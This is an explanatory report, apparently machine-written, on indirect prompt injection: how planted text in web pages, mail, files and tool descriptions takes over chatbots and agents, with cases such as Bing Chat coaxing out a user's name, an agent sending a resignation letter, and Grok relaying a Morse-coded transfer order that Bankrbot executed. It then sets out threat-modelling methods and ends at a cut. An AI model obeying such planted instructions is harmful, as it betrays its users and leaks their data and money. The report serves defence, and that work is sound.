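# Hidden takeover of deployed chatbots, and how an agent's authority widens exposure to attack

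## How a chatbot that reads outside material can be taken over

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on a chatbot through the material it reads. An outsider writes instructions into a web page, an email or a shared document. When a user later asks the chatbot something that leads it to that material, the chatbot follows the outsider's instructions instead of, or as well as, the user's. The outsider needs no access to the user's computer or account and never has to message the chatbot directly.

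Such a chatbot is built around a large language model (a model, for short), a program trained on text to continue whatever text it receives. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and produces them one at a time. Further training makes the model likely to continue a question with a helpful answer. The model's context is all the text available to it when it answers: the developer's instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far and anything the software has fetched.

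A model on its own can only produce text. To do anything else, it needs tools, such as functions for searching the web, reading mail or making a payment. The model writes a request for a tool, and the surrounding software runs the tool. A chatbot that calls tools over several steps to carry out a task is an agent. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes the mechanism as a loop in which software acts on the model's output, adds the result to the context, and runs the model again. Text that enters the context at one step therefore normally remains there in later steps.

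### One takeover, step by step

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of a user looking for an apartment. The version below adds hypothetical details.

1. An outsider posts a listing on a rental site. Besides the usual description, the page contains a passage addressed to any AI model that reads it, directing the model to recommend this apartment whatever the user's criteria. This passage is the planted instruction. If the outsider hides it in the page's code or sets it in invisible type, a person looking at the listing sees nothing odd.
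2. The user, who has never heard of the outsider, asks the chatbot for a two-bedroom apartment within a certain budget and close to a station.
3. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of text that names the search function and the search terms. The software runs the search, opens the listings and collects their text.
4. The software adds that text to the context. The developer's instructions, the user's criteria and the outsider's passage now stand in one sequence.
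5. The model continues the sequence. If the continuation follows the planted instruction, the chatbot is in the state that security researchers would call compromised, and that the rest of these pages call a takeover.
6. The user receives a fluent recommendation, with reasons, for an apartment that fits the criteria less well than others did.

Up to the fifth step, the chatbot has done what its developer built it to do, so there is no break-in to detect. The takeover is called "hidden" because of the sixth step, where the user sees the answer and perhaps a link, but not the text that produced it, and a slanted recommendation looks much like an honest one.

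A takeover can also end in an action. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in the company's web browser. A model that OpenAI had trained to find such attacks placed an email in a test user's inbox, with an instruction to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead. OpenAI found this attack internally and used it to train a more resistant version of the agent. The case differs from the apartment-hunter's mainly in that the browser agent could send mail, while the apartment-hunter's chatbot could only give advice.

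### The first systematic account

In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues named indirect prompt injection and gave it its first systematic treatment in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Their central argument, drawn from computer security, is that when a model retrieves outside text, processing untrusted text resembles running untrusted code. An ordinary program treats the words in a document as data, but a model takes instructions in natural language, so a sentence in a retrieved page can work like a line of code. If this is right, most attacks on computers should have a counterpart here, and Greshake and colleagues looked for counterparts to data theft, fraud, malware, intrusion and denial of service.

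The researchers began with mock-up applications, in which a model's search, email and memory tools returned prepared content. Vice reported that after the first version of the paper was published, the team gained access to Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which ran on GPT-4. Microsoft's Edge browser could show Bing Chat in a sidebar and, with the user's permission, let it read the open page. The researchers placed instructions in an HTML comment, a part of a page's source that browsers do not display. The user only had to have the page open and did not need to ask about it.

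In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked whether the user had plans, and then what work the user did. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked about topics and pen names. Once it had a name, it urged the user to click a link whose address contained the name in scrambled form. Clicking would have sent the name to the attacker. (Sending private data out in this way is called exfiltration.) The planted text gave the model its goal and an instruction to avoid suspicion, but no topics or persuasion techniques. Bing Chat's filters let through instructions from a page that they blocked when a user typed them, and in most cases the model followed the planted instruction for the rest of the session. In *Indirect Prompt Injection on Bing Chat*, a note from March 2023, the software developer Simon Willison called feeding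 chatbots arbitrary untrusted text "a huge recipe for trouble".

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated these attacks on 2023 systems but did not measure how often they worked. One attack, against a code-completion tool, was much less effective inside larger projects. Models have since become harder to fool with a bare command. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an early attack could be as simple as writing direct instructions to AI agents into a Wikipedia article, while the most effective recent ones look more like the social engineering that con artists use on people. The comparison with running code still applies because models still have the property it rests on.

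### Instructions and data in one stream

Database programmers have dealt with a related problem, SQL injection, for almost thirty years. Suppose a website asks for a visitor's name and builds a database command by joining its own text to whatever the visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, can change what the command does and perhaps read every customer's record. The remedy is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and passes the visitor's text separately as the value for that slot. The database engine then cannot interpret the text as a command, whatever the visitor types.

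NIST compares prompt injection to SQL injection because data and instructions share a channel in both. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned against relying on that comparison. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, its technical director for platforms research, David C, wrote that engineers who know SQL injection tend to expect a similar remedy for prompt injection, but none exists. Parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection because a database engine handles commands and values differently, whereas a model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV containing a hidden line that tells it to approve the candidate, nothing guarantees that the model will treat the line only as data. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after the security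 term "confused deputy", which means a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into acting on their behalf. He thinks it quite possible that prompt injection will never be eliminated as SQL injection can be, and concludes that designers should work on reducing its likelihood and impact.

Developers of chat systems wrap each piece of text in tags that mark it as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, and train models to give some tags more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined why this labelling fails. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same under every tag, the classifier could learn only from the trace left by the tags themselves. The researchers then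 put real user messages inside tool tags, which is roughly what happens when a web page contains a command. In four models, the classifier still gave the "user" label an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent, so the models internally represented text that sounds like a user's as user text, whatever its tag.

An agent is more likely to obey a planted command when it mistakes the command for user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command fixed and varied the text around it. The agent complied 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70 per cent when it registered most. They examined activations in mid-sized models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the mechanism may differ in the largest systems. Most of the models they attacked ignored a plain planted command. Ye and colleagues attribute this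 to training on familiar attacks rather than an understanding of where text comes from. If they are right, resistance to known attacks is a poor guide to resistance to new ones.

Models also confuse sources when nobody is attacking them. Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, gave 20 models a pasted text to edit, followed on the next line by a casual remark from the user. The models worked the remark into the edited text in 7.7 to 66.7 per cent of cases. Markers around the pasted text lowered the rate significantly in 19 of the 20 models, including from 19 to 2 per cent in Claude Opus 4.8 and from 32 to 11.7 per cent in GPT-5.6-sol. Adding an instruction to leave out anything outside the markers reduced the rate to zero in both. The result shows that current models do not reliably infer unmarked boundaries in their input. It provides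 little evidence about attack rates, because the error is the reverse of an injection, with the model treating the user's words as data, and no adversary was trying to imitate the markers.

*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced the first quantitative measure of this ability and found no dedicated mechanism for it in any of nine models. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning produced reliable separation without making the models less useful. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed the architecture instead. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a word normally has the same embedding wherever it comes from. ASIDE applies a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data tokens, so a word in an email starts out different from the same word in an instruction. The model still has to learn to treat the rotated tokens as data. The software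 also has to know which text is data, which is easy for an email client and harder for a general chatbot. Across six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, average attack success fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one test but only from 45 to 36 per cent on another.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that some such shortfall is unavoidable in the usual design. Imagine a detector that sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must decide whether the text is trusted or untrusted, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate that any detector can achieve is

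½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the two never overlap. An error rate of zero thus requires that they never overlap. At the level of single embeddings they plainly do, because the word "should" has the same embedding in a developer's instruction and in a stranger's web page. For the deeper layers, where context has altered the representations, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not derive it.

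They also note that no finite training can cover every way of encoding a message, and conclude from both points that a model of this kind cannot guarantee that its decisions to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory depend only on the meaning of untrusted text and not on its encoding. The theorem rules out only a guarantee, so it is consistent with a model that fails once in ten million attempts as well as one that fails every other time. It does not cover systems with a separation that the model cannot override, such as those where ordinary software outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead. This exception is most useful to deployers, who can rarely redesign a model but can require a software check before a payment. Such a check would not have helped the apartment-hunter, whose chatbot called no forbidden tool but went wrong in its choice of words.

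Developers do not expect to eliminate prompt injection either. OpenAI compares it to scams aimed at people and says it is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", though the company expects to keep making attacks harder and more expensive.

### Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and false sources

Three other problems resemble indirect prompt injection, but the measures that work against them are often wrong for it. One is jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. The user is the attacker and sees every answer. In indirect prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, and the attacker may never see the conversation. NIST distinguishes the two by what the attacker controls. In a jailbreak, the attacker controls the queries to the model, while in an indirect injection, the attacker controls a resource that the model will read. A planted instruction may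 borrow a jailbreak's phrasing, but suspending abusive users' accounts does not stop a stranger from planting instructions in a web page.

Data poisoning, or tampering with training data, happens before the chatbot is in use. NIST gives the example of an attacker who buys some of the web domains that a training dataset points to and replaces their content. The poisoned data changes the model's parameters, so it can affect everyone who uses the model. An instruction planted in outside material does not change the parameters and works only while it is in the context, although some chatbots save notes that can bring it back.

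A third problem that resembles a takeover is false source material. If a listing claims a balcony that does not exist and the chatbot repeats the claim, the chatbot is still doing what the user asked, but with bad material, whereas a planted instruction changes the task. In practice the two can be hard to separate. OpenAI reproduces an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that was written as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It included the false claim that the recipient's assistant was authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to a compliance system, and the instruction depended on that claim. In testing, with one particular request from the user, the email worked half the time. Filtering out such a message is much the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. The user may not be able to tell the difference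 either, because a listing that exaggerates its merits can produce the same bad recommendation as one that orders the model to rank it first.

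## Listing what the chatbot reads and who can write there

Since a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data, anyone who can put text in front of a chatbot may be able to steer it. A deployer can identify those people before any attack happens, usually with a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, by what path and with what effect. For indirect prompt injection, the threat model lists everything the chatbot reads, who can write to each source, and what planted text could make the chatbot do. Together, these describe the system's attack surface.

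### The source table

The table below has one row for each source read by a hypothetical office assistant that answers staff questions, handles mail and calendars, searches the web and helps developers with code. The entries are typical, but a real deployment will differ, especially in the last column, which the deployer can fill in from the system's logs.

| Source | Who can write there | Do they need an account? | Would a person see the text? | How often the chatbot reads it |
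|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's operator; often sellers, advertisers and commenters too | Not to run a site; usually a free one to comment | Often not, because browsers leave out comments, metadata and invisible text | Whenever a request leads to a page |
| Search results | Anyone whose page ranks for the query | No | Seldom; the user sees the answer, not the full list | For most questions about the outside world |
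| Incoming mail | Anyone who has the address | Any mail account | Not if the text is invisible or nobody opens the message | Whenever it searches or summarises the inbox |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone whose invitations the calendar accepts | Any mail or calendar account | The title, yes; a long description, seldom | Whenever it checks the schedule |
| Shared files | Everyone with editing rights, and the authors of files that staff upload | To edit, yes; to send in a file, no | The visible text, yes; white text and metadata, no | On request |
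| Code repositories | Maintainers, authors of imported packages and, in public projects, anyone who files a bug report | Usually a free one | Developers see the code they review, but rarely the packages it imports | At many steps of a coding task |
| Knowledge base | Staff, and customers if it takes in support tickets | Usually a staff login | Rarely, once the entry is in | For nearly every internal question |
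| Tool results | Whoever runs the service, and whoever supplied the data it returns | Depends on the service | Seldom; the software passes the result straight to the model | After every tool call |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer, who can change them in an update | A developer's account | At installation, if at all | At every step, if the software keeps them in the context |

A source is outsider-writable if someone other than the chatbot's user or operator can place text in it. Every source listed here qualifies, except perhaps a knowledge base that contains only what staff have written. Requiring an account does little to keep outsiders from writing to a source if accounts are free.

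Text also moves from one source to another. A search tool returns web pages, so anyone who can publish on the web could write text that appears in its results. If a clerk copies a support ticket into the knowledge base, the base then contains the customer's words, even if only staff can edit it. The second column should therefore name whoever first wrote the text, not the last system that stored it. If the chatbot has a memory, its saved notes need a row too, since they can contain text from any of the other sources.

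The visibility column depends on what the software passes to the model, which may be more than a person sees on screen. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Ben Gibney of the security company Forcepoint reports that text a mail program would not show took over an email summariser that had no safeguards. Trend Micro's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III* (2025) describes a similar test with shared files, in which instructions inside Word documents led a test agent to run harmful code. Both were laboratory tests on systems the researchers had built, so they show that such attacks are possible but not how often they work against commercial products.

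Tool descriptions are easy to leave off the list because people rarely think of them as content. The model uses these short texts to learn what each tool does and when to use it. In an attack called ToolHijacker, researchers added a crafted description to a library of tools, which biased the agent towards choosing the attacker's tool before it had called any tools.

### Four delivery routes

Greshake and colleagues sorted the ways planted text can reach a chatbot into four groups: passive, active, user-driven and hidden. A deployer can check the table against these groups to find gaps.

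In a passive attack, the attacker plants text where the chatbot is likely to retrieve it, such as on a web page the attacker has pushed up the search rankings or in a code package that many projects import. A company whose assistant answers questions about software can check its exposure by running the twenty most common questions through the assistant's search tool and noting who operates each site it returns.

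On the active route, the attacker sends the text to the victim, usually by email. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers exposed and Microsoft has since fixed. According to *Mitigating The Risks Of Prompt Injection* (Smith, 2026), a single email could make the assistant leak sensitive data without the user clicking on anything or even opening the message. A deployer can test for this exposure by emailing a harmless, distinctive sentence from an outside address, asking the assistant about something else, and checking the logs to see if the sentence entered the context.

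Users can also paste an attacker's text into the chatbot themselves. Greshake and colleagues cite an exploit in which a website added a hidden instruction to any text a visitor copied, so the visitor pasted both into ChatGPT. Attackers can also persuade people to try a prompt written in a language they cannot read. A chat window that shows pasted text in full before sending it gives users a chance to notice anything they did not mean to copy.

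The hidden route is a set of ways to conceal a planted instruction, and it can be combined with any of the other routes. The attacker may put the words in an image, encode them, or plant only a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one from somewhere else. In the last case, a reviewer who reads the first page sees little more than a link. The table therefore has to cover every address the agent can open during a task, as well as the ones where it starts.

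### What the attacker knows and controls

Researchers who test agents usually assume that the attacker has little access. The benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo, for example, place the attacker's text in data that a tool returns while the agent works on a legitimate task for someone else. In the usual setup, the attacker controls only that result. They cannot see the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or the conversation, cannot change the user's request, and need not be present when the agent reads the text.

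This reasonably describes a stranger sending an email, but a deployer should not rely on attackers knowing so little. If the chatbot is open to the public, an outsider can get an account, learn how it behaves and rehearse the attack. An attacker may also write to several sources at once.

Some attackers are allowed to write the text a chatbot reads. The landlord in the apartment example writes the listing, and a hotel writes its own entry on a booking site. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) examines this kind of attacker, a provider who plants instructions in the description of its own product. The paper tests the attack on proactive agents, which offer suggestions without waiting for a request.

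The provider in the study could write only the text attached to its own product. It could not see the user's private data, alter the product's public facts, or change the agent's tools and permissions. It also did not know why a particular user might want the product, but the agent had that information because it could read the user's notes and history. So the planted text directed the agent to look up the user's needs, connect them to the product, and offer help with the next step. The text held nothing about any individual, so the provider could use it unchanged on every user, and no private data had to leave the agent.

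Wang and colleagues built 144 cases by combining 24 decision tasks with two user profiles and three levels of product quality. GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six different models simulated the user, who made the final choice. The researchers ran every case in three agent environments, once with neutral product text and once with planted instructions. With the planted instructions, the average share of cases in which the simulated user chose the provider's product rose from 9.5 to 86.9 per cent in the first environment, from 15.9 to 62.8 per cent in the second and from 27.0 to 60.6 per cent in the third.

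Much of the effect came from the use of private data. In the first environment, with GPT-5 also playing the user, an instruction to keep the product in focus raised acceptance from 11.8 to 43.8 per cent. Adding an instruction to connect the product to the user's own needs raised acceptance to 79.9 per cent, while adding offers of help instead lowered it to 34 per cent. The personal argument also had to be correct, as the simulated user refused every proposal that the researchers replayed with an unsuitable configuration.

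All the users were models, so these percentages are not estimates of how people would behave. Every product met the user's core requirements, so the study covers steering among plausible options, not the sale of something useless. In a follow-up with only 25 tasks and conversations of up to five exchanges, the number of tasks with full approval of the provider's goal rose from two to six.

The result still gives a deployer reason to record, in each row of the source table, who would gain from a slanted answer as well as who can write there. A login does not keep a provider out, and the agent has to read the product description to compare products.

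### What researchers have found on the web

Until 2026, most evidence about planted instructions came from demonstrations. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Google searched for pages containing phrases familiar from planted instructions, used its Gemini model to check whether each phrase was out of place, and had people review the remaining pages. The last two steps were needed because most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

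Many of the genuine cases were harmless. Some site owners wanted AI assistants to change their tone as a joke, others wanted summaries to include useful context, and businesses promoted themselves. Some sites tried to keep agents away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. A few cases were attempts at theft or destruction. SecurityWeek describes instructions to collect credentials and email them to an attacker, and others to delete every file on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and that most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or playing pranks.

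Google also found that its malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no count, so the rise could have been from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive also leaves out most social media.

Counts are available from Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a study published the same month. The researchers took about half of the October 2025 Common Crawl, 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They searched it for 3,963 phrases and checked the matches by a partly manual procedure. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Two search engines for internet-connected machines, Censys and Shodan, brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts. Khodayari and Acharya sorted them by aim, sometimes giving one instruction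 more than one:

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop reuse of personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruption was simple, such as a demand for random numbers. Only 157 instructions contained something like a destructive command, and 13 were meant to obtain secrets. The public web of late 2025 held thousands of attempts to annoy or repel AI systems, but very few attempts to steal through them. Two thirds of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier already contained a planted instruction at that time.

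In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had written about 81 per cent of the instructions. Another 18 per cent were in material that other people supply and the site hosts, such as job adverts. Only 2 per cent came from users, for example in comments.

Across all three sources, 87 per cent of the instructions were invisible to a human visitor. More than half were in HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of a page and browsers do not display. A chatbot that receives only the text of a page never reads these headers, so a deployer needs to know which parts of the server's response the software passes on. By contrast, when the security company Palo Alto Networks analysed its own monitoring data in March 2026, it found that ordinary visible text was the most common method, at 37.8 per cent. Invisible text was common in both samples, but a filter that looked only for it would miss many instructions.

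Khodayari and Acharya also tested 100 of the instructions on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the page. When software had reduced the page to plain text, the models obeyed 3.9 per cent of the time, and the smallest models 8 per cent. When the models received the page's code, the rate was 1.1 per cent, partly because the code was so long that a fifth of those runs ended in errors. The closed-source models obeyed in 5 of 800 runs across all formats. The test covered only summaries, so it does not show whether an agent with tools would act on the instructions.

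From these figures, we can roughly estimate that a chatbot opening a million random pages from this crawl would find about eight with planted instructions and, at the plain-text rate, obey roughly one in 25 of those. Real exposure could be much higher, because the search missed instructions in other languages, in images and in unfamiliar wording. Chatbots also don't choose pages at random, so an attacker can aim a page at the questions users ask.

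### Attempts at theft and destruction

Security companies have looked for the more dangerous cases. In April 2026, Mayur Sewani, a researcher at Forcepoint, published ten examples from live sites in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Five have serious aims: to obtain an API key (a password for software), transfer $5,000 through PayPal, send a payment to a donation link, delete files, and gain access to a site's administration page. The other five, including one that asks for a poem about corn, promote a site or its author, alter a summary or try to make the AI refuse to answer.

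Intent is hard to judge from the text alone. The request for an API key also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a security puzzle. One of the refusal instructions is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani interprets as cover in case somebody inspects the code, though it may be a joke. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani took the repeated wording on several sites as a sign of organised tooling, but it could also come from people copying jokes from one another.

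Palo Alto Networks found a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts, disguised in different ways, to make an AI advertisement checker approve it. Palo Alto Networks knew of no confirmed case of such an attack succeeding against a checker in use.

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from July 2026, describes a payment scam built around a coding task. The attacker set up false documentation for a Python library and filled it with keywords so it would rank in searches. The attacker also placed text outside the visible area of the page, and in metadata meant for search engines, telling AI agents they had to buy a $3 licence to clear an error. An agent that paid received a fake key. Zscaler traced ten code repositories, each linked to a similar site, to the same attacker. In a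 second scam, a site imitating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, contained instructions for models to rank it first.

Zscaler built a test agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it on the first site with 26 models. Four paid: two Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. On the DeBank imitation, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each accepted the false site in one set-up, but no model did so when it also had the real site for comparison. Zscaler calls these results "measurable real-world impact", which goes too far, since the tests ran in a sandbox without real money.

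The company reports overlap, so a deployer who adds up their cases will count some twice. Forcepoint and Palo Alto Networks both list the $5,000 PayPal request, and the sites that Zscaler linked to the payment scammer it described include a running-shoe site from Palo Alto Networks' report.

### Hidden text in court filings

Planted instructions have also turned up in documents that one party sends to another. According to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026), a Brazilian court fined two lawyers who had put white text on the white background of a petition. The text instructed the court's AI tools not to challenge the petition, whatever other instructions they had. Smith reports that the court's system flagged the command and blocked it.

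The second case, Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group, was decided in Connecticut on 6 August 2026, according to Alston & Bird's citation. A man representing himself hid instructions in a filing for any AI reviewer to agree with him and reverse an earlier ruling. 404 Media reports that someone working at the court found the hidden text, and that the court does not use AI to process documents. He lost his electronic filing privileges. His later filings contained more hidden text, which consisted of jokes.

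Neither attempt worked, but both came from people with a clear stake in what the reader would conclude. Smith argues that the opposing lawyer is the reader most likely to run such a document through AI. He also thinks most of the risk lies in material written once a dispute is expected, because people writing earlier had no reason to address an AI. The same reasoning applies to other files from outside, such as CVs and contract bids.

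### Evidence of actual victims

The best-documented loss came through posts on the social network X, not a web page. In May 2026, an attacker used two AI agents there to take about $200,000 in cryptocurrency, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok*. The attacker posted a message in Morse code, which Grok, the network's chatbot, decoded and repeated in a public reply. The decoded text was a transfer order addressed to Bankrbot, an agent that moves cryptocurrency. Bankrbot treated the reply as a genuine order and transferred tokens out of a wallet linked to Grok's account. A Bankr developer said 80 per cent of the money had come back.

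Bankrbot read Grok's posts, so anyone who could get Grok to repeat a sentence could write to one of Bankrbot's sources. Bankr had once blocked orders from Grok for this reason, but it did not carry the block over to the newest version of its agent, so a source table made for the earlier version would have been out of date.

There is no comparable evidence for the web cases. The cryptocurrency wallet in the payment scam Zscaler described had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, so the payments may have come from earlier frauds. The site also offered the same false licence to human developers. Google, Forcepoint, and Khodayari and Acharya identified no victims.

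Their methods could hardly have found victims, because they examined pages and not the agents that read them. A site can also show its planted text only to AI agents and serve an ordinary page to the archive's crawler. Victims may not notice an attack, since the answer they received looked normal. The small number of known victims is therefore weak evidence that few exist, and a deployer cannot use it to estimate how often attacks succeed. Criminal interest also seems to be growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

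## Working out what a taken-over chatbot could do

The source table shows who could take over a chatbot. What they would gain depends on the chatbot's authority, which is everything it is able and permitted to read, change, send or spend. Exposure grows faster than the number of features, because text from any source can in principle set off any action. Deployers tend to add authority one feature at a time, so judging each feature separately is natural, but it can understate the exposure.

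### Counting the paths

Suppose the first version of the office assistant can only search the web and answer its user. Web pages are its only source that outsiders can write to, and replying is its only action, so an outsider's only attack is to plant text in a page that leads the assistant to give a slanted answer.

The company then lets the assistant read incoming mail and send new messages. This adds three paths. A planted message can make the assistant send mail or slant its reply to the user, and a planted web page can now make it send mail too. Later the company adds two more sources, calendar invitations and shared files, and two more actions, writing files and making payments.

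| Version | Outsider-writable sources | Actions | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search helper | Web pages | Reply to the user | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Mail assistant | Web pages, incoming mail | Reply, send mail | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Full office assistant | Web pages, incoming mail, calendar invitations, shared files | Reply, send mail, write files, make payments | 4 × 4 = 16 |

Between the first version and the last, the total number of sources and actions rose from two to eight, while the number of paths from a source to an action rose from one to 16. Each new action adds one path for every source, so adding payments created four. A reviewer could easily overlook one of these, the path from calendar invitations to payments, because nobody connected the calendar for making payments.

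The paths multiply because the model chooses each tool call based on everything in the shared context, and nothing limits a source to particular actions. Ordinary software can impose such limits, for instance by disabling payments once a stranger's email has entered the context, and each limit removes paths. If the assistant could also write to its own memory, that fifth action would add four paths whose effects might outlast the task.

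A single takeover can also use several paths at once. An attacker who gets in by mail can make the assistant both slant a reply and send a payment. David C therefore equates the impact of prompt injection with the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. For the full office assistant, a deployer can ask what a hostile stranger could do in an afternoon with the company's mail account, shared drive and payment system.

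### What the count leaves out

Sixteen paths are not 16 times as dangerous as one. The count ignores how often the chatbot meets planted text on each path, how often the attack works, and how much is lost when it does. If the deployer can put even rough numbers on these, the expected yearly loss is

Σ (n × p × L)

where the sum runs over all the paths, n is the number of times a year that the chatbot reads text planted for that action, p is the share of those attempts that succeed, and L is the average loss from a success.

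For example, an assistant that opens 10,000 web pages a month would meet about one planted instruction a year, at the rate Khodayari and Acharya found in their sample of the web. If it obeys 4 per cent of them, close to the plain-text rate in the same study, and each spoiled answer costs $50, the path from web pages to replies costs $2 a year. Suppose also that attackers send it 20 messages a year to try to trigger a payment, that one in 100 works, and that the average loss is $5,000. The path from mail to payments then costs $1,000 a year, or 500 times as much. The mail figures are invented, and few deployers will have good ones, but the mail path would still cost more if the guesses were wrong by a factor of ten.

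The three quantities also affect one another. Authority raises the loss directly and probably raises the number of attempts, because an agent that can pay is worth attacking. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Sewani, the Forcepoint researcher, similarly describes a browser assistant as low-risk if it can only summarise, and as a high-impact target if it can send mail, run commands or process payments.

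### The confused deputy

Extra authority can make a program unsafe even if nobody changes the part that goes wrong. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how this happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. Users could name a file where the compiler would write debugging information.

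Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language. The statistics file was in the compiler's directory, so the company gave the compiler permission to write there, but the directory also held the billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write its debugging output to that file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

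Hardy could not find a mistake in the code that wrote the debugging file. The code was correct when it was written and "became wrong" when Tymshare added the new permission. Foreseeing the problem would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The path count requires the same work, because every new action has to be checked against every existing source.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two parties and had no way to express which one it was acting for. It was supposed to use the company's permission for statistics and the user's for debugging output, but when it asked to open a file, the operating system checked both. Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file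 and grant the right to use it. Under that design, users would pass the compiler a capability for their own output file, and a user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one to the compiler.

An office assistant is in a similar position because it may use the user's mail account, the company's payment account and the developer's access to other services. The compiler received the file name in a place reserved for the user's choice, so a programmer could attach the user's permission to it. A model has no equally dependable record of who asked for what, which is why David C calls it "inherently confusable". He repeats a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have its privileges reduced to that party's. An office assistant with a stranger's message in its context could then do only what the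 company would let that stranger do.

Applying the principle strictly would close most of the 16 paths, but it would also prevent some of the work companies buy such an assistant to do, such as paying a genuine invoice that arrives by mail. Security researchers have therefore looked for combinations of authority that are dangerous enough to forbid, so that deployers can allow the rest.

### The lethal trifecta

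The best known of these combinations enables data theft. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three ingredients: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three because the untrusted content delivers the instructions, the private data is the target, and the external channel gets the data out.

The second version of the office assistant has only four paths, but mail alone gives it the full set, because the inbox contains private messages, strangers can send messages to it, and the assistant can reply.

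Users can also combine the ingredients by accident when they connect tools that were harmless on their own. Willison worries in particular about the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, because it encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. Sometimes a single tool has all the ingredients. The official connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, could read private projects and public bug reports that anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes where an attacker could read them.

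Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had found this kind of theft, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. A vendor can do that for its own product, but not for a combination of several vendors' tools that a customer has assembled.

### EchoLeak: from one email to leaked data

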